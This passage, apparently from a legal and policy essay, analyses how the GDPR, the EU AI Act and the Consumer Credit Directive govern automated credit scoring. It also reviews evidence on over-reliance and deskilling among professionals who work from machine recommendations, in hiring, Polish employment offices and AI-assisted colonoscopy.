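The directive therefore removes much of the bank's advantage in employing a nominal clerk, because the applicant can request a review whether or not the clerk has a real part in the refusal. However, the directive does not prohibit automated refusals or require the bank to justify them under an exception.

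The directive also requires the bank to explain the assessment, even if only the agency knows how it calculated the score. Banks will have to get enough information from their agencies to give that explanation, presumably by requiring it in their contracts.

The bank may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, so a reviewer cannot approve a loan out of sympathy. If the reviewer approves a loan by mistake, the bank generally cannot cancel it later on the ground that the assessment was faulty, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. A mistaken refusal has no comparable consequence for the bank. The article does not specify how competent the reviewer must be or how quickly the bank must answer.

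Article 18 may also affect the automatic cut-off directly. It requires an assessment to use information on income and expenses, and forbids basing the assessment only on credit history. A bank that refuses applicants using a score based only on past payments may breach that rule, although it could argue that the full assessment is required only before it lends.

Article 18 already provides an explanation for ordinary consumer loans, so Article 86 of the AI Act adds little for them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) excludes loans secured by a mortgage, however, while the AI Act covers the systems that score mortgage applicants. If a bank clerk uses such a system but really makes the decision, Article 86 may be the applicant's best way to get an explanation.

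### The case side by side

The table assumes that the agency runs the scoring system, except where it states that the bank does.

| Case and law | Trigger | Who can act | When | What they can obtain | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, software refuses: Article 22 GDPR | The refusal and the score behind it | The applicant; a data protection authority, even without a complaint | Exceptions must exist before the first refusal; review follows a request | Human review from the bank; an order against an agency without an exception; compensation | Bank and agency must each show an exception; the applicant must show any damage |
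| B, clerk confirms: Article 22 GDPR | The score; also the refusal if the clerk's part is only token | The applicant; a data protection authority, even without a complaint | The agency needs an exception before scoring; review follows a request | Review of the score if the agency has an exception; review of the refusal only if the clerk's part is token | The bank must show that the clerk's part is real; the agency must show an exception |
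| C, clerk decides first: Article 22 GDPR | Nothing, unless the score reverses the clerk's decision | A data protection authority can check the order of events | During an investigation | No review; the applicant can still get a copy of the score | The bank must show that the clerk really decided |
| A, B and C: AI Act, agency | The purpose of the scoring system | The market surveillance authority; the applicant can complain to it | From 2 December 2027, unless an older model stays unchanged | Corrections, a recall or a fine, but no new loan decision | The agency must document compliance before using the system |
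| A, B and C: AI Act, bank | The bank runs an AI scoring system itself | The market surveillance authority; the applicant can request an explanation | From 2 December 2027, with the same exemption for older models | Corrections or a fine; an explanation if no other EU law provides it | The bank must show that it assigned competent overseers |
| A, B and probably C: Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing in the credit assessment | The applicant | After the assessment, under national rules due from 20 November 2026 | An explanation and a human review by the bank | The applicant need not show that the score was decisive |

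### Cases under one law or neither

If a bank's fraud software mistakes a genuine payslip for a forgery and automatically refuses the loan, only the GDPR covers the case. The refusal affects the applicant as much as a low credit score would, so the bank needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act excludes fraud-detection software from its high-risk category, so Article 26 of that Act does not require the bank to have anyone oversee it.

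A baker who trades under their own name and wants to borrow €10,000 for an oven could be in the same position. Under the Commission's draft, point 5(b) does not cover a system that scores such a business using only business data. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that sole traders are natural persons. The GDPR still protects the baker against an automatic refusal, because the baker's business data are also personal data. The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover the loan, because it is for a business.

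Only the AI Act's oversight duties apply when a landlord buys an AI-generated credit score, reads it alongside references, meets the applicants and chooses someone else. The agency must ensure human oversight of its system, since the draft covers scores used for access to housing. Article 22 does not apply, because the landlord makes a real decision and the score is not decisive. A rejected applicant can obtain a copy of the score but probably no explanation of it, as the landlord is not a deployer and the credit directive does not cover tenancies. AlgoSoc suggests that the AI Act could also be the only law that helps where a system uses no personal data. This will be rare in credit, because a score attached to an applicant is personal data.

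Neither law's rules on human judgment apply if the landlord instead adds up points in a spreadsheet, two for a permanent job and one for a good reference, and then makes a real choice. The spreadsheet is not an AI system, and the decision is not solely automated. The rules also do not apply when software automatically refuses a loan to a limited company based on its balance sheet, because the GDPR protects only natural persons and the Commission's draft does not treat systems that assess only companies as high-risk.

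## What happens to human judgment when people work from machine recommendations

Suppose a credit officer reviews 40 loan files in a day and agrees with the software's correct recommendation every time. The bank has made 40 good decisions, and no applicant has grounds for complaint. But the officer has had little practice at judging loans alone, and after a few years of this may no longer be able to do it.

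### Four different effects

Four effects are easily confused when people talk about a cumulative loss of judgment:

- Over-reliance in a single case: a person accepts a recommendation that the information in front of them gave good reason to reject.
- Loss of skill: a person who used to judge such cases well gets worse at it for lack of practice.
- Loss of staff and institutional knowledge: the people who can judge such cases leave, and the organisation either does not replace them or trains their successors only to work with the machine.
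- Loss of authority: a person can still judge the case, but the organisation demands a justification for departing from the machine and none for following it.

Over-reliance can be visible in a single loan file. If the software counted the same €8,000 debt twice and a clerk signed the refusal anyway, anyone who reads the file can find the mistake. A single file may also show signs of lost authority, such as a compulsory box for explaining overrides, but it takes many files to tell whether the box discourages clerks from overriding. Detecting a loss of skill requires comparing the same people's unaided work at different times. A loss of staff appears in personnel and training records, but may not change the loan files.

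A single case of over-reliance does not amount to a cumulative loss of skill, and that loss can build up without any over-reliance. The credit officer was right to agree 40 times, so a bank could eliminate every careless agreement and still end up with staff who cannot judge a loan. Over-reliance and loss of skill can also reinforce each other. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, lists automation bias as one of three mechanisms behind the loss of clinical skills.

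Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the much wider claim that small steps in AI development could add up to a loss of human influence over society, without any sudden takeover. They cite earlier work on how competition pushes institutions to automate internally to operate faster. A bank that takes two days to decide on a loan while its rivals take a minute faces a small version of that pressure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The narrower worry about banks and employment offices does not depend on that assumption, because staff can lose practice even if the software never improves.

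### Recruiters and bankers who had been warned

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals use biased recommendations. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers within a time limit and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well on these tasks.

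About a third of the professionals decided without machine recommendations. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how an applicant's gender had affected the grade.

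The professionals followed both systems equally often, in 55% of cases according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, so the researchers concluded that the problem was algorithm aversion (an unwillingness to follow a machine) rather than automation bias.

Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair system. The generic system, which was biased, led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

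The 45% override rate would not by itself show an employer that its staff were overseeing the software vigorously, because tossing a coin between two applicants would produce a rate of about 50%. Agreement of 55% is only a slight pull towards the software's choice, but if that pull is in the same direction over thousands of decisions, it can reverse which group does better.

The experiment took place online, with only a few euros at stake, and participants never met the applicants. In a real bank, a manager's expectations might influence decisions more than the software does. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said their role was to represent their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab (2025), reporting on the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone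 is not enough to prevent discrimination, which seems consistent with the results.

In an American hiring experiment, people followed the machine much more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked participants to choose three of five candidates for interview, first without AI and then with recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a software vendor's summary, reports that there were 528 participants and that they reproduced the bias almost perfectly.

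The choice of candidates may explain part of the difference. Four of the five candidates in the American experiment were equally qualified, so participants could accept a biased recommendation without choosing a less qualified candidate. The applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals their own reasons to prefer one. If biased advice has the most influence when candidates are hard to tell apart, each rejection will often look defensible on its own, and the bias will be visible only when someone compares many decisions.

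Explaining the software to people may not help much. In an experiment that researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds with the algorithm and an explanation of how it worked. Child welfare experts in the UK did correct an algorithm's mistakes, according to the same article. Such experts often know things about a family that are not in the software's data, and they can check its recommendations against that knowledge. HRD reports that one intervention in the American experiment reduced the bias by 13%, leaving most of it in place.

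### Poland's employment offices

Polish employment offices used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could get. The software calculated a score from 24 answers, eight from existing records and 16 entered by a counsellor after an interview. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of people got the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. Most people with the third profile got no support.

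Counsellors could change a profile but hardly ever did. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. At that rate, a counsellor with the average caseload of 234 unemployed people would have changed one or two. Lack of awareness cannot explain the low rate, since 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once.

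Counsellors could accept a profile without doing anything further, but to change one they had to type a justification. The software also warned them that it registered all changes, which the ministry could then check. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions, so even a two-sentence justification would have added noticeably to the work.

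The 0.58% figure is therefore at least as much evidence that counsellors have lost authority as that they over-rely on the software, since a counsellor may think a profile is wrong but leave it alone to avoid the paperwork. More training on automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act mentions, would do little for that counsellor. It might help more to remove the warning, or to also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where counsellors agree with the profile.

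The figure also understates how much judgment counsellors used. One question asked why the person found it difficult to take up work and offered 22 possible answers, none of which covered homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told the researchers that she ticked "too much competition" for someone without an address. Counsellors also dealt with homeless people by making sure they ended up in the third profile, whatever the software calculated. These decisions could determine what help a person got, but they did not necessarily count as changes of profile.

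Unemployed people had little protection against this hidden judgment. The ministry advised counsellors not to show them the questionnaire or the possible answers, and the unemployed could not appeal against the result. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied statistics from 100 offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right of appeal.

Filling in the forms this way also reduces institutional knowledge. If a counsellor records "too much competition", anyone who later uses the files to study unemployment will not learn that the person was homeless. The counsellor knows, but the office loses that knowledge when the counsellor leaves.

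The counsellors' authority went mainly to other officials. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that before the reform about 90% of unemployed people belonged to a legal priority group, so local staff had to choose who got the few available places. The ministry could not directly command local offices, but it could develop their software. The paper found that the ministry and the public administration, rather than programmers, had much of the discretion in designing the algorithm, and that the algorithm departed from the law it was supposed to apply.

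A later government withdrew the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that it breached data protection standards. The figures on how often counsellors changed the system's results cannot show whether they had by then become worse at assessing people themselves. That would have required testing them in 2014 and again in 2019.

### Doctors who switch between AI and no AI

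The most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Researchers usually measure a doctor's performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence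 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier, and their patients less likely to have adenomas. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

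The results with AI also raise doubts about whether AI caused the decline. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but a change in patients or workload would be expected to lower detection rates both with and without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Replying to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating.

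Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They may have grown used to waiting for the marks on the screen, and so paid less attention on days without AI. It would be surprising if doctors with 28 years of practice forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. The Polish researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was on. Attention may also recover faster than skill.

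A Norwegian trial supports this distinction. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
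|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A decline as large as the Polish one (adjusted ratio 0.69) therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The comparison is rough because the trials counted different things, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

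The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it is less of a concern for a hospital that gives up its system for good, but it could still affect a patient whose examination falls on the day the system fails.

Other studies found no decline or even an improvement. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors, in which those with high detection rates continued to improve in examinations without AI and the others did not change significantly. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients may have affected some of their results. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy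 training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality measures among doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy evidence so far is a reason to test whether doctors lose skill, but is not enough to assume that they do.

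### Thin evidence from offices

There is little evidence of this kind from credit, legal or administrative work. The hiring experiments and the Polish employment offices show what people do with recommendations, but not whether they get worse at deciding without them. The claim that credit officers lose their skill therefore rests mostly on analogy with doctors and pilots.

The analogy is imperfect because spotting an adenoma depends on visual attention, while judging a loan involves reading documents and weighing reasons, some of which a bank can write down in a manual. Credit officers might therefore keep their skill longer. But a laboratory can confirm within days whether a growth was an adenoma, while a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. It usually doesn't find out which refusals were mistakes, so a credit officer could easily fail to notice that their judgment was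 getting worse.

There is even less evidence on the loss of staff who can decide without a machine recommendation, though the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a bank has 40 credit officers who have all decided loans without a score. Each year 10% of them leave, and the bank trains their replacements to work only with the score. After seven years, 19 of the original officers remain, and after 15 years, eight. The bank still employs 40 credit officers, and the eight may have lost none of their skill, but the other 32 have been trained to work only with the score. Banks' training records could show whether this is happening.

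Automation is not the only cause of such losses, so a before-and-after comparison could easily overstate its effect. Polish employment offices were already short of staff when they began using the profiling software. The software added to the remaining staff's work because they had to profile everyone registered with their office.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Some doctors consider the word "deskilling" misleading. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, as happened with calculators and autopilot. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can take more care in inspecting the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter.

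The argument is serious because AI may prevent cancers. In an American study presented at a medical conference and reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients in the "AI era" developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21% earlier. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes higher detection across US veterans' hospitals, although a quarter of the 124 doctors surveyed worried about over-reliance. If these benefits are real, a hospital that made doctors practise without AI would miss more growths today to preserve a skill it might rarely need. But the benefits are not yet certain, because comparing two eras also picks up every other improvement in care, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown a reduction in bowel cancer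 cases or deaths.

Van de Sande and colleagues qualify their argument by warning that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions do not preserve the skills people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and measuring performance with and without it separately. Misleading automation is the hardest of the three situations to prepare for, because people who can no longer judge a case themselves will notice an outage but not bad advice from a working system.

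Whether the machine is "better" also depends on the comparison. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without, so a hospital that began measuring then would credit the AI with an improvement of 2.9 percentage points. But the same group of doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had AI, 3.1 points more than they later found with it. A change in patients may explain the drop, but a hospital without the earlier figures would not know there had been one. A bank that first tests its credit officers ten years after buying the software would have the same problem.

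The argument is weaker for credit than for colonoscopy. A scoring model trained when interest rates were low may misjudge borrowers when rates rise, and the officers best placed to notice would be those who still assess applicants themselves. Credit officers and recruiters also make some judgments that are not predictions. How much a career break for childcare should count against someone is partly a question of fairness, and software cannot be more accurate than a person on a question with no measured outcome. A bank could reasonably let its staff forget how to calculate default risk by hand, as long as some can still tell when the calculation has gone wrong and have the authority to act on it.

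## Whether individual review rights can prevent a gradual loss of judgment

A bank could give every refused applicant a prompt and careful review by a competent person and still have fewer people each year who can judge a loan without a score. The argument that individual review rights cannot prevent this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A review right concerns one decision about one person.
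2. Its remedy is a new look at that decision.
3. Cumulative loss of judgment lies in the pattern of many decisions, each of which may be correct and lawful.
4. The pattern need not wrong any of the people decided about in a way that the right recognises.
5. An organisation can therefore comply fully with the review right while its people lose the ability, opportunity or authority to decide such matters themselves.

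A bank that receives many requests for review might still keep its officers in practice without intending to. The likelihood depends on how many people ask, how long each review takes and which files the reviewers see.

### A lender with 200,000 applications a year

Suppose a lender's officers used to spend 20 minutes on each of 200,000 applications a year. That took about 66,700 hours, or 42 full-time officers each working 1,600 hours and deciding about 4,800 applications. Software now decides all the applications and refuses 60,000 of them. The lender has a valid exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, and an officer spends 20 minutes reviewing any refusal that an applicant contests.

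| Situation | Files that people judge | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 200,000 | 66,700 | 42 |
| 0.5% of refused applicants ask for a review | 300 | 100 | Less than 0.1 |
| 10% ask | 6,000 | 2,000 | Just over 1 |
| All ask | 60,000 | 20,000 | About 12 |

The 0.5% rate is an assumption, but the result does not depend much on it. At that rate, one officer could do all the reviews in about two hours a week. If requests were 20 times as common, the lender would still need little more than one full-time officer.

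If every refused applicant asked for a review, about 12 officers would have full-time work, but they would practise only part of their old job. They would never see the 140,000 applications that the software approved, because nobody asks for a review of a loan they got. They could therefore notice if the software became too strict, but not if it became too generous. They would also see the software's score before reading the file, unless the lender hid it.

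Reviewers would also learn less from the results of their decisions. Suppose one loan in 20 defaults. When the officers approved 140,000 loans a year, they could learn from about 7,000 defaults. If they now overturn 30 of 300 contested refusals, they will see one or two defaults.

Applicants would probably request fewer reviews as the software improved, because fewer of them would have a good reason to contest a refusal. The review right would then give less practice to the people who would have to notice if the software stopped working.

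### Kaminski's account of the GDPR

A defender of the GDPR could reply that the review right was never meant to prevent a gradual loss of judgment on its own. Margot Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019) describes the GDPR as a "binary" system that combines individual rights with systemic governance, in which regulators and companies work together to control how companies use algorithms.

Kaminski distinguishes three kinds of concern about algorithmic decisions. Dignitary concerns are about people's dignity and autonomy, such as when an applicant objects to a machine deciding their future without anyone listening to them. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasons for a decision are legitimate, such as whether a lender should count someone's postcode against them. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can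 fully address concerns about dignity and justification, and that no single approach can address all three.

The lender's loss of judgment is mainly an instrumental concern, because the danger is that nobody will notice or correct later mistakes. If Kaminski is right, the review right is likely to be weak here, and the GDPR's systemic rules are likely to matter more. The argument against review rights may therefore be sound without being a good argument against the GDPR as a whole.

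### Rules that reach beyond one decision

Article 22 contains a prohibition as well as a right to review. Under SCHUFA, the prohibition applies even if nobody complains, and EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* calls the article a "systemic limit" on automation. If no exception applied to the lender, its staff would have to take a real part in its decisions, which would keep many of its officers practised in making them. The premise that a review right concerns one decision is therefore true of human intervention under Article 22(3) but not of Article 22 as a whole.

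Supervisory authorities can also act against a whole practice. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Italian authority fined the food delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for not checking that their automated decisions about riders, and the data behind them, were accurate. Article 22(3) does not expressly require such checks. The authority was enforcing a duty to examine the system, not just to reconsider the case of any rider who objected.

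Neither reply helps much once the lender has a valid exception and accurate software. The prohibition determines whether the lender may automate its decisions, but it does not require the lender to keep a minimum number of staff who could make them. An authority that checked the software for errors might find none even if the lender's last experienced officer had left that year.

### One case that changes an industry

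A single request can affect many people besides the person who made it. SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased the disputed score and had given OQ enough information. The CJEU answered the Wiesbaden court's questions anyway. Its answer applies to credit agencies throughout the EU and, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, to data providers generally.

Reviews can also improve the software. If the lender's reviewers overturn 60 refusals because the software mistook parental leave for unemployment, the lender can correct the software for every later applicant. The premise that the remedy is a new look at one decision is therefore accurate about what the applicant can demand, but it understates the effects a review may have.

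Even so, most of the wider changes would not help preserve judgment. In SCHUFA, the CJEU listed safeguards that a national law authorising automated decisions must contain. Apart from the applicant's own rights, they concern sound statistical methods, correcting inaccurate data, reducing errors, security and preventing discrimination. Credit agencies could adopt all of these without giving credit officers any more practice. Correcting the parental leave mistake would even reduce the number of reviews.

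In *Primitives of Legal Protection in the Era of Data-Driven Platforms*, Hildebrandt is more optimistic about rights. She argues that people need a right not to be subject to automated decisions without a justification they can contest, together with strict limits on the data that companies collect and their purposes for collecting it. In Hildebrandt's view, these protections would interrupt the seamless operation of data systems and leave people room to determine their own lives. A lender that had to defend each refusal with a real reason would need staff who understood such reasons. But if the law accepted standard reasons, software could write all 60,000 of them. Edwards and Veale doubt that even a right to an explanation would fully remedy the harms algorithms cause.

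A better reply is that the European guidelines require the reviewer to be competent. If the lender lets its last competent officer go, it can no longer provide a proper review, and it breaches Article 22(3) the next time someone asks for one. A lender that fully complies therefore cannot lose *all* of its judgment.

This sets a very low minimum. At 300 reviews a year, the lender needs one competent person for 100 hours. It can train that person itself or hire an experienced officer from another bank. Hiring works as long as other banks still train officers, so each lender can comply while relying on a supply of experienced officers that all of them are depleting.

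### Impact assessments under Article 35

Article 35 of the GDPR addresses the premise about patterns more directly, because it makes controllers examine a whole processing operation. A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. This specifically includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people if significant decisions are based on it. The decisions do not have to be *solely* automated, so a lender cannot avoid the assessment by having clerks confirm the refusals.

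The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to data subjects, and set out measures against those risks. Where appropriate, it must ask data subjects or their representatives for their views. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, it must consult the supervisory authority before processing begins.

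*Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (Kaminski and Malgieri, 2019) connects these assessments to individual rights. The individual tools mainly make a system understandable to the person who invokes a right, while the systemic tools bring expertise and oversight into the system as a whole. An assessment can do some of both. The lender might use it to work out what to tell refused applicants and to decide who will check the software in five years.

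In a good assessment, the lender would ask who could tell if the software began to misjudge self-employed applicants, and who could decide those applications until the software was corrected. Article 35 allows the lender to ask this but does not clearly require it. The assessment concerns risks to people's rights and freedoms, and a loss of skill among staff harms applicants only if the officers later leave, the software gets worse, and nobody notices. A lender could leave out this chain of events and still produce a detailed assessment.

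The omission is more likely because the lender does its assessment before the software starts, when it still employs 42 experienced officers and can truthfully describe its human safeguards as strong. It must review the assessment if the risk changes, but when it loses staff slowly, it has no obvious date for the review.

The lender also has an interest in the outcome of its own impact assessment. Moniz (2026), in *DPIAs' role in fundamental rights governance*, argues that these assessments make controllers quasi-judicial actors who have to resolve conflicts between fundamental rights. The lender would weigh a distant risk to future applicants against a saving of more than 66,000 staff hours a year. The GDPR does not oblige it to publish the result, so applicants and consumer groups may never learn how it decided.

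The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft of the proposed GDPR reform dated 21 May, provides for a single EU list of operations that require an assessment, and for a common template and method. If the template included a question about who could take over the decisions without the software, every lender that has to do an assessment would have to answer it. EDRi supports harmonisation but worries about the accompanying list of exempt operations, which controllers might treat as permission not to assess risk at all.

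### Who can complain about a pattern

Article 80 of the GDPR lets non-profit associations complain or sue on people's behalf, and member states may allow them to do so without a mandate. In a 2022 case between Meta and a German consumer association, the CJEU held that an association acting without a mandate need not first identify the individuals affected.

An association could therefore challenge the lender's automated refusals without finding a refused applicant willing to sue. This makes a case much easier to bring, but the association must still allege that data subjects' rights have been infringed. If the lender has a valid exception, explains its refusals and reviews them properly, a fall from 42 officers to one does not in itself infringe those rights.

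Luminate's *The Data Delusion* describes an individual claim that was poorly suited to a collective concern. David Carroll, an American professor, sought his data from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, partly because he thought it would help show how large-scale data use was affecting democracy. He challenged the company's liquidation in the public interest and lost. The lender's applicants would be in a weaker position, because even a complete copy of their data would not show whether the lender's staff could judge a loan.

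It is less certain over a longer period that the pattern wrongs nobody. Suppose the software begins to fail in year ten, and the only reviewer has never decided a loan without it. An applicant whom the lender then wrongly refuses has a good complaint, because no competent person reviewed the refusal. The right covers this harm, but by then the lender has lost the people who could have prevented it. An authority can order a proper review within weeks, but training credit officers may take years.

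*Binary Governance* argues that individual rights may be needed to hold regulators and companies to account, because the GDPR mostly provides for cooperation between them and leaves the public out. The public may also find one person's story of discrimination easier to accept than an agency's statistics, and such stories can influence how regulators treat a whole industry. But a loss of judgment produces few such stories while the software works, because applicants who got a loan or were rightly refused one have no striking injustice to report.

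### The exceptions for contract and consent

Even with all these replies, the lender can automate all its decisions if the exception for contracts applies. EDRi warns that the exception can become circular, because a company can design a service around automation and then argue that the service makes automation necessary. For example, the lender could advertise loan decisions within one minute, which is too fast for any officer.

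A loss of judgment can make the necessity exception easier to claim if an authority measures necessity by the cost of returning to manual decisions. In the Austrian energy case, the authority accepted automation partly because manual checks would have required about 18 employees. While the lender still employs 42 officers, it has to explain why they can no longer decide loans. After they leave, it can point to the cost of recruiting and training 42 replacements.

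The reform could make this argument unnecessary. In its May draft, the Council of the EU again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But a recital still appeared to accept the contract exception even where a person could make the decision, so the Commission's main change may have survived longer than the first Council draft suggested. The same recital appeared to require the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. That test would compare programs only with each other, not with a credit officer.

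Explicit consent also leads to this result. An applicant who needs €10,000 this week may sensibly agree to an automated decision to avoid waiting, and has no reason to consider the training of the lender's staff. If 200,000 applicants freely make that choice each year, the lender's officers have no initial decisions left to make.

### A real but shrinking human part

The lender could avoid Article 22 altogether by keeping an officer in every decision. Suppose it shows the officers a score and cuts the time it expects them to spend on each file by two minutes a year, from 20 minutes to six. After seven years, the officers spend 20,000 hours a year on 200,000 files, and the lender needs about 12 of them instead of 42.

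At 20 minutes, the officers clearly decide. At six, they may still play a real part in straightforward cases, though probably not in difficult ones. No single two-minute cut makes their role a token one, and Article 22 does not prohibit moving closer to solely automated decisions. An authority that investigates in year three will find officers who read files and sometimes reject the score. It could reasonably conclude that the decisions are not solely automated, in which case the applicants have no right to review under the GDPR.

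EDRi observes that meaningful human review becomes harder to provide as the number of automated decisions grows. Human involvement before a decision also becomes harder to provide. The lender tends to assign the officers' remaining time to the tasks it considers most useful, such as checking documents. The officers may therefore lose the most practice in weighing an applicant's circumstances, even though they still handle every file.

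### Harms to no identifiable person

Some of the harm from lost judgment falls on people and organisations that will never apply to the lender for credit. Other banks lose a source of experienced recruits. A financial regulator that used to hire former credit officers may find fewer people who can tell whether a lender's software makes sense. The lender's own officers lose some of their professional skill, but Article 22 protects them only against decisions about themselves.

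Viljoen (2021) argues that a central wrong in the data economy is that it creates or deepens unequal relations between people, and that the answer is to move from individual data-subject rights towards more democratic institutions of data governance. Viljoen is concerned with social inequality rather than the skills of credit officers, but individual rights have a similar limit in both cases. Giving each applicant more control over their own data does not give anyone a say in whether the lender keeps people who can decide loans.

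Such a say might come through a works council with a vote on staffing, or a public authority that could require banks to retain some capacity for unaided decisions. Both have drawbacks. A requirement to keep 42 officers would preserve their jobs whether or not the officers helped anyone. Article 22 does not specify how many would be enough, and it is a poor basis for setting a number because it protects people from certain decisions and does not regulate how a business allocates its work.

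### What individual review rights do well

The review right still serves a different purpose from a staffing rule. A refused applicant usually wants the loan, or at least a fair hearing, and a duty to monitor software provides neither. An inspector may find that the software is accurate in 99% of cases, but that finding does not help an applicant to whom the software attributed another person's debt. A reviewer can correct the mistake and approve the loan.

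The applicant may also know facts missing from the lender's data. A gap in income may have been a year spent caring for a parent, and a missed payment may have resulted from a bank's error. The rights to express a point of view and contest the decision let the applicant present such facts to someone who can act on them. Monitoring the whole system might eventually reveal that it treats carers badly, but only if the lender records which applicants are carers.

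Kaminski's dignitary and justificatory concerns matter even when the software is right. An applicant who learns the reason for a refusal, answers it and gets a considered reply has some part in the decision, even if the refusal stands. A lender with excellent officers would not meet these concerns if it never let them speak to applicants.

An individual right also lets people go to court when an authority does not act. The CJEU's broad reading of Article 22 arose from OQ's appeal against the Hesse commissioner's decision, which the national court could review in full.

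## Whether the AI Act's oversight duties can prevent a gradual loss of judgment

The AI Act seems better placed than an individual right to stop a lender from losing the people who can judge a loan, because its duties do not depend on a refused applicant's objection. The strongest argument that they can prevent a gradual loss of judgment has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The loss endangers fundamental rights, which human oversight must protect under Article 14(2).
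2. It arises when people use a system for its intended purpose.
3. The system's design and instructions can reduce it.
4. The Act makes someone watch for such risks for as long as the system is in use.
5. Providers and deployers must therefore act against the loss, even if every single decision is correct.

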